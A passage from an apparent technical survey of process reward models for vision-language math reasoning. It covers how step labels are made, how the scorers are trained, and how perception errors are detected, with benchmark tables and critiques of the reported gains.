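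PerceptionProcessBench directly tests the ability to catch perception errors. It uses 1,000 puzzles from PuzzleVQA, which come with accurate descriptions of their images. GPT-4.1 reworded each description and wrote a version with one subtle error, such as a wrong colour, number or position. This gives 1,000 correct descriptions and 1,000 altered ones.

The PRMs trained with perception labels have F1 scores of 66.8 (3 billion parameters) and 70.3 (7 billion). PRMs of both sizes trained without those labels score 33.3. A scorer that calls every description correct gets the same score, because its F1 is 66.7 on the correct descriptions and 0 on the altered ones. The Qwen2.5-VL models the PRMs were trained from score 46.8 and 56.3, so training without perception labels made them worse at this task.

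This is strong evidence that PRMs trained only on labels for reasoning steps do not learn to check image descriptions. It is weaker evidence of how well the trained PRMs would do on mathematical diagrams, because PuzzleVQA's abstract patterns resemble the RAVEN puzzles that dominate the training data, and a misplaced angle label may be harder to notice than a wrong colour.

### Keeping only the reliable labels

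Labeling steps with judge models or planted errors requires a capable model to review or write solutions. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead filter Monte Carlo labels, keeping a step only when the labels from a weak and a strong completing model agree. In *Athena*, the two models are Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

The filter works because a weak model's success is good evidence that a step is right, and a strong model's failure is good evidence that it is wrong. On the human-labelled text data described earlier, pairs of one weak and one strong model produced labels that were 94% to 95% accurate, compared with 82% for two weak models and 86% for two strong ones.

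The filter can discard examples of perception errors. If the weak model always fails from candidate B's misread 9 while the strong model sometimes re-reads the figure and succeeds, their labels disagree and the filter drops the step. This avoids a false positive label, but the PRM loses an example of a misreading.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their PRM on about 5,000 samples selected this way, starting from an ORM trained on about 600,000 solutions. They doubled the weight of samples with incorrect steps. The table shows accuracy when each scorer chooses among eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All the PRMs in the table start from that ORM.

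| Selection method | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71.6 | 44.7 |
| ORM | 72.8 | 45.1 |
| PRM, 5,000 random samples | 73.6 | 45.4 |
| PRM, 5,000 filtered samples | 74.8 | 46.2 |
| PRM, 5,000 filtered samples, errors doubled | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| PRM, 300,000 unfiltered samples, errors doubled | 75.5 | 46.4 |

The PRM trained on the filtered set performs nearly as well as one trained on a set 60 times the size, but filtering explains only part of this result. Filtering adds 1.2 points on MathVista and 0.8 on WeMath over a random set of the same size, and the PRM trained on the random set already beats majority voting. Most of the 300,000 samples seem redundant. With 10,000 filtered samples, the PRM outperformed the one trained on the full unfiltered set.

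On eight AMD MI250 processors, filtering the data cut labelling time from 20 days to 10 hours and training time from 12 hours to 12 minutes. These figures do not include the ORM.

How Athena's PRM compares with VisualPRM depends on the policy model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Athena's PRM chose better solutions on all seven benchmarks. With InternVL2.5-8B, it was ahead on four and behind on three, including MathVerse, where it scored 26.1% to VisualPRM's 35.8%. VisualPRM was trained on solutions by InternVL2.5 models, which may explain its advantage on those three.

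Li and colleagues choose whole solutions instead of single steps, and need no second model. Their ranking favours solutions with two properties. The first is a mix of correct and incorrect steps, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the share of steps labelled correct. This value is highest when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. The second is a high average Monte Carlo score among the steps labelled correct. This lowers the rank of solutions like candidate B, whose first step was labelled correct with only two successes out of 16.

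Training on the 10% of VisualPRM400K version 1.1 selected with this ranking matched the full dataset's F1 on human step labels and beat training on a random 10% by about 4% in relative terms. The method can avoid doubtful labels but cannot correct them. A false step still looks reliable if most completions from it guess the right answer.

### Cost, errors and the need for a stronger model

| Source of labels | Main cost | Typical error | Needs a stronger model? |
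|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 5 cents per step | Slips and inconsistent standards | No |
| Sampled | Up to 16 completions per step | False steps pass through recovery or guessing | No, but needs a reference answer |
| Judged | Review by a strong model | The judge misreads the image or is too strict | Yes |
| Planted | About one model call per solution | Valid later steps count as wrong, and errors may be unnatural | A capable one, but it need not find errors itself |

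The human figure comes from VisualPRM's test set. Wang, Gao and colleagues paid annotators about $37 per person-day, and roughly $1,440 in total. The annotators had the reference answers and could skip questions they did not understand. The researchers reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent batches with mistakes back for relabelling. At the same rate, labelling all of VisualPRM400K by hand would cost about $107,000.

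Sampling is likely to be much cheaper than human labeling. Wang, Liu and colleagues needed 20 days for 300,000 samples, which comes to 3,840 processor-hours, or less than $8,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. Human labels would also be affordable for a set of 5,000 carefully chosen solutions. They would cost about $1,500 at 5.6 steps per solution, the average in VisualPRM400K.

As models improve, labels sampled from their completions may get worse while labels from their judgments get better. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and check its own work, as the strong completing model, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. The model recovered from so many wrong steps that reaching the right answer was little evidence that a step was correct. A judge needs the same ability to notice and repair mistakes, so a developer with such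 a model would probably get better labels by having it review steps than by having it complete solutions from them.

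## Training the step scorer

Once every step has a label, developers train a VLM to predict the labels. A VLM normally produces text, so they also need a way to get a numerical score from it. Most scorers use the probability of a single token. Others write an analysis of the solution before giving a verdict, which takes longer but may catch more errors.

### Reading a score from one token

To choose each token, a VLM computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A PRM can use the same output layer to score a step. The developer prompts the model for a one-token verdict on the step and uses the probability of the favourable token as the score.

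Wang, Gao and colleagues train VisualPRM on solutions formatted as multi-turn chats. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds one step. The model learns to answer each turn with "+" or "-", and the probability it assigns to "+" is the step's score.

*MM-PRM* inserts a special marker token after every step instead. At each marker, it compares the logits of only two words, "Yes" and "No":

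pₜ = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these scores and the soft labels yₜ:

loss = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Candidate B's first step misreads the 8 as a 9 and has a soft label of 0.125. If the logits are 0.5 for "Yes" and 1.5 for "No", the score is 0.27 and the loss is 0.44. The derivative of the loss with respect to the "Yes" logit is p − y, here 0.14, so training lowers the score slightly. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the score is 0.125. With a hard label of 1, the derivative would be −0.73, and training would raise the score of this false step.

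Both designs can score all steps in a single run of the network because the solution is already written. One run produces a prediction at every position, each based only on the text before it, so a 12-step solution with 12 markers gets 12 scores at once. VisualPRM does the same by filling in "+" as a placeholder for every reply and reading the probability of each placeholder.

This speed has two drawbacks. The scorer judges each step without seeing the later ones, so it can't consider whether the solution later contradicts or repairs it. In VisualPRM, the placeholder after a wrong step also marks that step as correct in the text the scorer reads before judging the next one. A neutral marker like *MM-PRM*'s avoids this second problem.

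### Predicting a step's value or its improvement

VisualPRM is trained by default to predict a step's value, meaning whether its Monte Carlo score is above 0. Wang, Gao and colleagues also tried training it to predict the advantage, the change in Monte Carlo score from the previous step. In that version, the model outputs "+" for a rise, "=" for no change and "-" for a fall, and the step's score is P("+") − P("-").

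The advantage is appealing for solutions like candidate B, whose second step applies the Pythagorean theorem correctly to a misread length. If that step leaves the chance of success unchanged, its label is "=", and the scorer doesn't penalize it for the earlier mistake.

Value targets worked better than advantage targets for VisualPRM. When it selected among eight solutions, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 41.1% with value targets and 37.4% with advantage targets, compared with 32.8% for a single answer. Its F1 on human step labels was 62.0 with value targets and 55.0 with advantage targets.

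Wang, Gao and colleagues blame noise in the automatic labels, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose two consecutive steps each have a true success rate of 50%. With 16 completions from each, the two counts are equal only 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the second step gets a "+" or a "-" by chance. The value label of either step is almost certain to be "+", since only one of its 16 completions has to succeed.

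The scanned letter example described earlier shows the effect on real data. The third step contains only the words "Steps broken down:", but its advantage label is "-" because two completions from it succeeded, compared with three from the previous step. More completions per step would reduce this noise, so the result is evidence only against advantage targets with 16 completions.

### Training past the first error

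Wang, Gao and colleagues train VisualPRM on every step, whereas Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake. In a direct comparison, training on every step raised best-of-8 accuracy from 40.6% to 41.1% and F1 from 61.6 to 62.0.

If training stops at the first error in each solution, the scorer isn't trained on later steps, but it must score them when ranking complete solutions. This is a reason to expect training on all steps to help. The benefit is small, perhaps because only about 10% of the training steps are incorrect and so few steps follow an error. It also depends on the aggregation rule, and the two versions differ by 0.1 points when solutions are ranked by their lowest step score.

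### Learning rate, base model and size

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. *MM-PRM* reports the best accuracy at 4 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate used to train its policy model, and a sharp drop at higher rates. It suggests that small updates help because they preserve more of what the model has already learned when PRM training changes its task from writing to judging. The best rate also depends on the data and the batch size, so 4 × 10⁻⁶ is only a starting point. VisualPRM used 1 × 10⁻⁵.

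A larger scorer isn't always better at finding errors. On VisualPRM's human-labelled test set, the 3-billion-parameter PRM trained by Ong and colleagues had an F1 of 61.9, while their 7-billion-parameter one had 58.6. They counted a step as correct whenever "+" was more probable than "-", and didn't tune this cutoff. The cutoff may explain part of the gap, because training data with mostly correct steps can make a scorer too generous, and a stricter cutoff might have helped the 7B model more than the 3B one.

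The larger model did slightly better on other tests. It was better at detecting altered image descriptions, and the solutions it chose scored 0.1 to 1.1 points higher for three of four policy models and 0.4 points lower for the fourth.

The choice of base model seems to matter more. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary PRMs from several VLMs on the same data and had each choose among the same 16 solutions per question. The table gives the average gain over a single answer on MathVision, OlympiadBench, MathVerse and MathVista.

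| Base model of the PRM | Gain from best-of-16 | F1 on human step labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.5 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL3-14B | 7.8 | 61.9 |

Moving from InternVL2.5 to InternVL3 at the same size added 2.4 points, while moving from 8 to 14 billion parameters added 0.8. The F1 scores barely changed, so they would have been a poor guide to which PRM selects best.

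### Writing an analysis before the verdict

A scorer that answers with a single token can do little reasoning about whether a step is right. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) have the scorer first write a short analysis of the whole solution. It then labels each step 0 or 1 in turn, and the probability of 1 is the step's score. Because the analysis comes after the complete solution, it can use later steps to assess earlier ones.

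The scorer starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a VLM already trained to reason at length, and is trained in two stages. For the first stage, Chen and colleagues took solutions from VisualPRM400K version 1.1. They labelled a step incorrect if its Monte Carlo score was at most 0.125 and correct if it was at least 0.75, and excluded steps with scores in between from the training loss. Kimi-K2.6, a larger VLM, then analysed each solution and judged its steps. The researchers kept an analysis only if its judgements matched the Monte Carlo labels. With up to three retries, 83% of the solutions with only correct steps passed, compared with 47% of those with an incorrect step. This stage used 1,378 solutions with about 5,600 labelled steps.

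The second stage is reinforcement learning on 40,000 solutions that have step labels but no written analyses. The scorer writes 16 analyses with verdicts for each solution, and training favours those with higher rewards. Most of the reward comes from the macro-F1 of the verdicts, which is the average of the F1 on correct steps and the F1 on incorrect steps. The rest is for giving one verdict per step, following the format and keeping the analysis to a moderate length.

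Candidate C shows why the group used macro-F1. The correct labels for its four steps are 1, 1, 0, 0. A scorer that approves all four gets half of them right, but its macro-F1 is 0.33 because it finds no errors. If it catches the error in the last step but misses the one in the third, its macro-F1 is 0.73. Since most steps in the training data are correct, a scorer that approves everything would score higher on plain accuracy than on macro-F1.

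Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing few labels, but they compare figures with different units. The first stage's "5.5K" counts steps, whereas VisualPRM's "400K" counts solutions. The two stages together use about 41,000 solutions, roughly a tenth of VisualPRM's set. The 40,000 solutions in the second stage carry 165,000 step labels. They were selected from a larger set already labelled with 16 completions per step, so the method reduces the training data but not the labelling required.

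#### The baseline behind the 20-point gains

The main result is a gain of 21.8 to 23.4 points from choosing among eight solutions instead of taking a single answer from the policy model. The table gives average accuracy over MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse, WeMath, LogicVista and MMMU.

| Selection method | InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 36.9 | 40.6 | 48.9 |
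| VisualPRM | 43.0 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| VRPRM, first stage only | 50.2 | 54.6 | 62.8 |
| VRPRM, both stages | 58.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |

The paper reports an average of 52.7 for VisualPRM with the 38B model, but the six scores in that row average 53.4. VRPRM scores 15.7 to 18.6 points higher than VisualPRM.

In the VisualPRM paper, InternVL2.5-8B averages 36.7% on these six benchmarks with one answer and 42.3% with a majority vote over eight. Majority voting, which needs no trained scorer, would therefore account for about 5.6 of the 21.8 points. The remaining gain of about 16 points is still far larger than the 2.4 points by which VisualPRM beat voting in its own best-of-8 test.

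The strength of the base model may explain much of this. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is newer than the InternVL2.5 policy models and was trained for long reasoning. It may be solving each problem itself and then approving the solutions that agree with its own. Such a scorer is useful, but a user could also just ask Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for the answer. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurately it answers the six benchmarks by itself, so it isn't clear that choosing among InternVL2.5's solutions gives better results than asking it directly.

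Training also differs from testing because the training prompts in both stages include the reference answer, which the group says it never shows the scorer in tests. A scorer trained this way could learn to check final answers against the reference instead of checking the steps. That should worsen its results without the reference, which makes the size of the gains more surprising.

#### Reinforcement learning or more supervised training

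Chen and colleagues compared the second stage, reinforcement learning, with further supervised training of the first-stage scorer on the same 40,000 solutions. Supervised training lowered the scorer's F1 on human step labels from 66.8 to 61.2, while reinforcement learning raised it to 69.2. They attribute the 8-point gap to the training objective.

However, the supervised run used training examples without written analyses, so it also taught the scorer to skip them. The first-stage scorer has an F1 of 61.6 with its analysis turned off, almost the same as after the extra supervised training. Losing the analysis could therefore explain most of the gap. A fairer comparison would add analyses to the supervised examples, but writing them takes work that reinforcement learning avoids.

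### Correcting the first wrong step

In *GM-PRM*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also have the scorer repair the solution. For each step, the scorer writes what the step is meant to do, whether the step matches the image and whether its logic holds, then labels the step "Correct" or "Incorrect". It stops at the first incorrect step and writes a corrected version of it.

The group trained this scorer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 solutions to geometry and function problems from VisualPRM400K. GPT-4o wrote the analyses and corrections, and the group kept those whose verdicts matched the Monte Carlo labels.

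The corrections feed into a variant of best-of-N called Refined-BoN. With N = 8, it works as follows:

1. The policy model writes four solutions and the scorer checks them.
2. If a solution contains an error, the policy model continues from the correct steps plus the corrected one. If the scorer finds no error, the policy model writes a fresh solution.
3. The scorer checks the four new solutions and picks one of the eight, preferring those in which it found no errors.

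For candidate B, the scorer should report that the first step doesn't match the image and replace the 9 with an 8. The policy model would then continue from the correct lengths and probably reach 25π. But if the scorer misreads the same badly printed digit, it could change an accurate step and introduce the error into a new solution.

Across six policy models and five benchmarks, the method gained 2.9 to 5.9 points over the average accuracy of the sampled answers. The comparison with majority voting covers only WeMath, where the method led by 3.5 to 4.9 points for three policy models.

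The corrections may contribute little. Zhang, Yan and colleagues measured how often at least one of the eight solutions is correct, which limits what any selection method can achieve. For three policy models, Refined-BoN raised this share by only 0.9 to 1.3 points over ordinary sampling. But it could also have produced more correct solutions to questions that already had one, making selection easier. A comparison with ordinary best-of-8 using the same scorer is missing, and would separate the benefit of correcting steps from the benefit of selecting among solutions.

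Written analyses also can't make up for every visual detail the scorer misses. VRPRM and GM-PRM keep the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into numbers, fixed during training. Training can teach the rest of the model to compare steps with the encoder's output more carefully, but it can't recover a digit that the encoder failed to capture.

### What an analysis costs

Chen and colleagues timed several scorers on the same hardware, with the following results per solution.

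| Scorer | Seconds | Tokens written | F1 on human step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPRM with analysis | 2.1 | 242 | 69.2 |
| VRPRM without analysis | 0.55 | 35 | 65.5 |
| VisualPRM | 0.41 | 10 | 62.2 |

The analysis makes VRPRM almost four times slower and raises its F1 by 3.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the output format, since the version without analysis writes all its verdicts in one list instead of answering step by step.

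In the experiments of Li and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B needed about 170 tokens for an average MathVista solution, so analysing such a solution may take about as much computing power as writing another one. With VisualPRM as the scorer, doubling the number of solutions from eight to 16 raised average accuracy by less than a point. Analysis would therefore be the better use of computing power if better selection raised average accuracy by about a point.

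VRPRM's lead over VisualPRM is much larger than that, but the two scorers also differ in base model and training. Chen and colleagues don't report best-of-8 results for VRPRM without the analysis, which would show how much of the lead comes from it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues don't report how much compute GM-PRM needs. It writes a separate analysis of every step up to the first error, so it is likely to need more tokens than VRPRM, which writes a single short analysis.

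### Predicting how reliable a score is

A Monte Carlo score from 16 completions is only an estimate, but cross-entropy training treats it as an exact target. BetaPRM (Li et al., May 2026) instead trains the scorer to predict a range of plausible success rates. For each step, the scorer outputs a mean μ, computed from the "Yes" and "No" logits as before, and a concentration κ, computed by a small added layer. A high κ means that the true success rate is probably close to μ.

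Together, the two numbers define a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. If K of N completions from a step succeed, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to that count:

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K of N completions and B is the beta function.

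Suppose the scorer predicts a mean of 0.8. The table shows the probability it assigns to two possible outcomes of 16 completions.

| Outcome | κ = 3 | κ = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 succeed | 9% | 23% |
| 8 of 16 succeed | 3.4% | 0.9% |

High confidence (κ) lowers the loss when the outcome is close to the mean and raises it otherwise. The scorer therefore does best by giving a high κ only to the kinds of step whose success rate it can predict well. A second loss term also penalizes a high κ when the mean is far from the observed share. In a test with one base model, this term raised best-of-16 accuracy by about one point.

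When the scorer ranks solutions, it can subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The standard deviation of the beta distribution is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

and the risk-adjusted score is μ − λσ, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Take two steps with a mean of 0.8 and a penalty of λ = 0.5:

- At κ = 3, σ is √(0.16/4) = 0.2, so the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70.
- At κ = 99, σ is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, so the score is 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78.

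An ordinary PRM would rate the two steps equally.

Li and colleagues compared BetaPRM with ordinary PRMs trained from the same four base models on the same data. When selecting one of 16 solutions, BetaPRM's accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher, averaged over four benchmarks. Its F1 on human step labels differed little, ranging from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher.

These selection results use a different rule from the one above. It takes the mean score and subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose σ exceeds a cutoff. The group chose the penalty and cutoff from a grid of 15 combinations, which could favour BetaPRM because the ordinary PRM had no settings to tune. A second, more reassuring experiment used the fixed penalty of 0.5 and gave the ordinary PRM a simple substitute for uncertainty, √(μ(1 − μ)). BetaPRM was still about 2 points ahead on average for both base models tested.

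That experiment also varied the number of solutions the policy model generates. The method samples four solutions and stops if the best one is clearly ahead after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it takes a strong competitor, cuts it off at a doubtful step and samples four new continuations from there, up to 16 solutions in total. Compared with always generating 16, this used 17% to 34% fewer policy model tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

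A high concentration means that the predicted success rate is reliable, but the step may still be false. If completions from a false step nearly always reach the right option by guessing, the step can get both a high mean and a high concentration.

### Weighting the training domains

Training sets for multimodal PRMs combine many sources of different quality. VisualPRM400K version 1.1, for example, has 38 subsets, ranging from geometry to scanned receipts. If every example counts equally, the largest sources dominate training, regardless of how useful they are.

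*DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025) learns a weight for each data source, which it calls a domain. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level fits the PRM's parameters θ by minimizing the weighted sum of the domain losses, Σₖ wₖLₖ(θ). The upper level tests the resulting PRM on a separate set of problems and adjusts the weights wₖ to reduce the error there. This raises the weight of domains whose examples improve results on the separate set and lowers the weight of those with noisy or irrelevant labels.

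The dataset of Ong and colleagues seems well suited to this treatment, since RAVEN puzzles dominate its error labels. Removing most of those puzzles by hand barely changed average accuracy, but two of the four benchmarks in that average also consist of puzzles, so RAVEN may have been more useful for them than it would be for geometry. The best weights depend on what the PRM is for, and a developer who learns them automatically still has to choose a separate problem set that resembles the intended use.

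## Separating a misread image from a faulty deduction

Candidate B's first step states that the triangle's legs are 6 and 9, although the figure shows 6 and 8. If a PRM gives this step a score of 0.2, it has probably caught the misreading. But a PRM that also reads the badly printed 8 as a 9 will give a low score to candidate A's true statement and a high score to B's false one. With only one score per step, we can't tell whether a low score comes from a false claim about the image, a faulty deduction or the PRM's own misreading.

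### How scorers fail on visual claims

*RelPRM* (Gui and colleagues, November 2026) reports a paired test in which VisualPRM was much better at spotting false calculations than false visual relations. The group also tested its own scorer, which is also called RelPRM. In the test's 400 fixed inputs, a calculation edit changes only the numerical result, while a relation edit changes only one phrase, such as "adjacent to", and leaves the numbers unchanged. Both versions of a step come with the same image, question and preceding text, and a tie counts as a failure.

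| Scorer | Calculation pairs ranked correctly | Visual-relation pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 95 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| RelPRM | 97 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

RelPRM halves the gap between the two kinds of edit, from 31 points to 15. In the triangle problem where VisualPRM scored the false description of a leg above the true one, RelPRM scores the true description 0.943 and the false one 0.426. But it scores the false calculation 20cos(60°) = 11 at 0.059, so it still separates true from false much more sharply in arithmetic than in descriptions of the image.

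*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 57 steps that VisualPRM misjudged by type of error. In 20 of them, VisualPRM missed a false description of the image, and in eight it missed a wrong formula or fact. Another 25 were correct steps that received low scores, 19 at the start of a solution and six at the end. Kuang and colleagues suspect that the low scores at the start come from training on Monte Carlo labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that steps with low scores often contain neither a misread image nor a faulty deduction.

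### Learning from a view of the evidence

RelPRM is VisualPRM trained further on scenes drawn by a program. Because the program placed every object, arrow and number, it can compute whether a statement about the scene is true, without sampling completions or using a judge model. The scenes test positions, comparisons, orderings and connections in graphs. Gui and colleagues combined 432,000 solutions from these scenes with 144,000 from VisualPRM400K to preserve the model's general skills.

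A label tells the model that a claim is false, but not where to look. The group therefore also made an evidence view of each image, which hides distracting objects and keeps everything the step depends on. During training, the same model scores the same step on both the evidence view and the full image. Let P_E(y) and P_F(y) be the probabilities it gives to the true label y on the two images. The extra loss is

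KL(P_E ‖ P_F) if P_E(y) > 0.5 and P_E(y) > P_F(y), and 0 otherwise

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Only the full-image judgment receives the correction.

Suppose candidate B's triangle is part of a crowded figure. For B's first step, the model gives "incorrect" a probability of 30% on the full image and 80% on an evidence view showing only the triangle and its labels. Both conditions hold, so training pulls the full-image probability towards 80%. If the probability on the evidence view were 40%, the model would still be judging the step wrongly on that view, so the view would have no influence. The ordinary loss on the true label applies in both cases.

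Further losses use edited images. Redrawing the 8 as a 9 would make B's statement true, so training penalizes the model unless the statement's logit is at least 1 higher on the edited image than on the original. If an edit doesn't affect a statement, its score should stay about the same. When two statements make the same claim in different words, an edit should change their scores similarly.

The table shows how much each part contributes. VisualProcessBench is the human-labelled test set released with VisualPRM, and RelProcessBench consists of new scenes from Gui and colleagues' program. Random guessing scores 50 on both benchmarks.

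| Training | VisualProcessBench | RelProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| With program-checked labels only | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| RelPRM without evidence views | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| RelPRM without edited-image losses | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| RelPRM | 66.2 | 68.4 |

Labels produce most of the gain on RelProcessBench, whose scenes come from the same generator as the training data. On VisualProcessBench, labels add only 1.2 points, and the two additional methods add 3.0. When Gui and colleagues removed the evidence views, the score fell by 1.7 points on VisualProcessBench and 1.1 on RelProcessBench. The additional methods also help more on cluttered or complex scenes. On the hardest part of RelProcessBench, labels alone raise the score from 56.8 to 60.8, and the full method raises it to 65.8.

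Dropping the two conditions on the evidence view also lowers the score on VisualProcessBench by 0.8 points. Even with distractors masked, the model misjudges 13% of steps, and without the conditions it would train on those wrong judgments.

Other PRMs do poorly on these relations. MM-PRM and URSA's scorer both get 50.3 on RelProcessBench, essentially chance. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Ong and colleagues trained with perception labels gets 62.3, the best result after RelPRM's. RelPRM scores the full image at test time, without an evidence view, so it should need about as much compute to run as VisualPRM.

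When choosing among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, RelPRM averages 42.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for VisualPRM and 40.5% for majority voting. It beats VisualPRM on six of them, with the largest gain on WeMath (5.4 points), and trails by 0.3 points on MathVision.

Gui and colleagues state that all methods ranked the same candidates. However, their seven VisualPRM scores are identical to those published earlier by Wang, Gao and colleagues, who found a 2.4-point gap between VisualPRM and majority voting, compared with 0.7 points in Gui and colleagues' results. If the VisualPRM scores come from the older paper, RelPRM and VisualPRM ranked different solutions, and RelPRM's 1.5-point lead over VisualPRM is uncertain. RelPRM's 2.2-point lead over majority voting is safer evidence.

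### Checking claims against a list of facts

Explicit visual premise verification (EVPV) checks a solution's visual claims at test time instead of changing how the scorer learns to judge them. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, designed it to work with any step scorer:

1. The policy model writes a solution and declares the visual fact that each step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
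2. An extractor, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter VLM, lists numbers, relations and structures from the image, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It runs once per question, and all candidate solutions share the list.
3. A matching procedure compares each declared claim j with the list and gives it a support value pⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. The support values of all M claims combine into one reliability value r for the solution.
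5. This value determines how much to shrink the scores of steps that declared a visual fact.

The formulas for the last two operations are

r = exp[(1/M) Σⱼ log(ε + pⱼ)]

α(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(r − 0.5)))

Rₜ = α(r) × Bₜ if step t declares a visual fact, and Rₜ = Bₜ otherwise

The constant ε is 10⁻⁶. The base reward Bₜ is 2u − 1, where u is the scorer's probability that the step is correct, so rewards run from −1 to 1 and 0 is neutral. The factor α(r) leaves rewards almost unchanged when r is high and shrinks them towards 0 when r is low. To rank solutions, the system converts each Rₜ back to the range from 0 to 1 and takes their geometric mean.

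Suppose candidate B's first step declares that the vertical leg is 9, its second declares that the legs are perpendicular, and the other two steps declare nothing. The extractor lists the vertical leg as 8 and the legs as perpendicular, both with confidence 0.95. The perpendicularity claim matches the extractor's output and gets a support value of 0.95.

The claim about the 9 should fail, but it passes under EVPV's default tolerance, which counts a number as supported if it differs from the listed one by less than 15% of the claimed value. For B, the difference is 1/9, or 11%, so the false claim also gets 0.95. With a tolerance of 5%, it would get 0. The reliability would then be √(10⁻⁶ × 0.95), or about 0.001, and the gate would be 0.007.

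The table assumes that the base scorer misses the misreading and gives every step of both A and B a probability of 0.9.

| Solution | Reliability r | Gate α(r) | Solution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B, 15% tolerance | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B, 5% tolerance | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.67 |

With the stricter tolerance, the gate moves B's first two steps to neutral rather than marking them wrong. This is reasonable, since either the policy model or the extractor could have misread the figure. But the gate weakens correct low scores as well as mistaken high ones. If the base scorer had detected the misreading and given B's first step a probability of 0.1, the solution would score 0.52 without the gate and 0.67 with it.

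### What the extracted facts contribute

Wang, Guan and colleagues also trained their own step scorer, EVPV-PRM, on 19,490 solutions from VisualPRM400K, then varied the evidence it received on VisualProcessBench.

| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.46 |
| Image and a plain caption | 63.38 |
| Image, with an empty fact list | 62.11 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.82 |
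| Extracted facts without the image | 54.93 |
| Neither | 48.23 |

The extracted facts add 5.35 points, and without them the scorer roughly matches VisualPRM's 62.0. The scorer does worse with shuffled facts than with none, so it relies on the list enough for false entries to cause errors. Removing the image lowers performance by 12.5 points, so the list can't replace the image.

The gate cannot explain the gain from adding the facts, because this test counts a step as correct if its reward is above 0, and multiplying a reward by a positive α(r) never changes its sign. The facts more likely help because the scorer receives them alongside the image. The gain is good evidence for extracting facts separately, but it doesn't show that the reliability formula helps.

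The same applies when EVPV is added to general VLMs used as judges. Their base rewards are always 1 or −1, so the gate does not affect their verdicts. But in the "with EVPV" condition, their prompts also include the extracted facts.

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 |
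| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |

The largest gain is for Qwen3-VL-235B, the model that wrote the extractor's training data. A 7-billion-parameter student is unlikely to read images much better than this teacher, although the teacher saw the correct solutions when it wrote the data. More likely, large models often don't read the image carefully when they judge a step, and a separate list makes up for that. However, GPT-4o mini lost 2.1 points on WeMath, and Qwen3-VL-30B lost 2.3 on MMMU.

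### Choosing among eight solutions with EVPV

The best-of-8 results are more mixed. The table shows accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B as the policy model.

| Benchmark | One answer | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.5 | 68.5 | 76.3 |
| MathVision | 17.0 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| MathVerse, vision-only | 22.8 | 35.8 | 29.5 |
| WeMath | 23.5 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| LogicVista | 36.4 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
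| MMMU | 56.2 | 60.2 | 67.8 |
| Mean of these six | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| "Overall" in the paper | 32.8 | 41.4 | 41.7 |

The paper's "overall" figures are not the means of the six benchmarks it shows. The one-answer figure matches the mean of five, excluding MMMU, while VisualPRM's is close to its published average over seven, including DynaMath. Comparing means over the same six benchmarks is fairer and puts EVPV-PRM 1.3 points ahead of VisualPRM. With the 26-billion-parameter policy model, EVPV-PRM leads by 1.0 point, though VisualPRM is again better on MathVision and MathVerse. With the 38-billion-parameter model, EVPV-PRM leads on all six benchmarks, by an average of 4.2 points.

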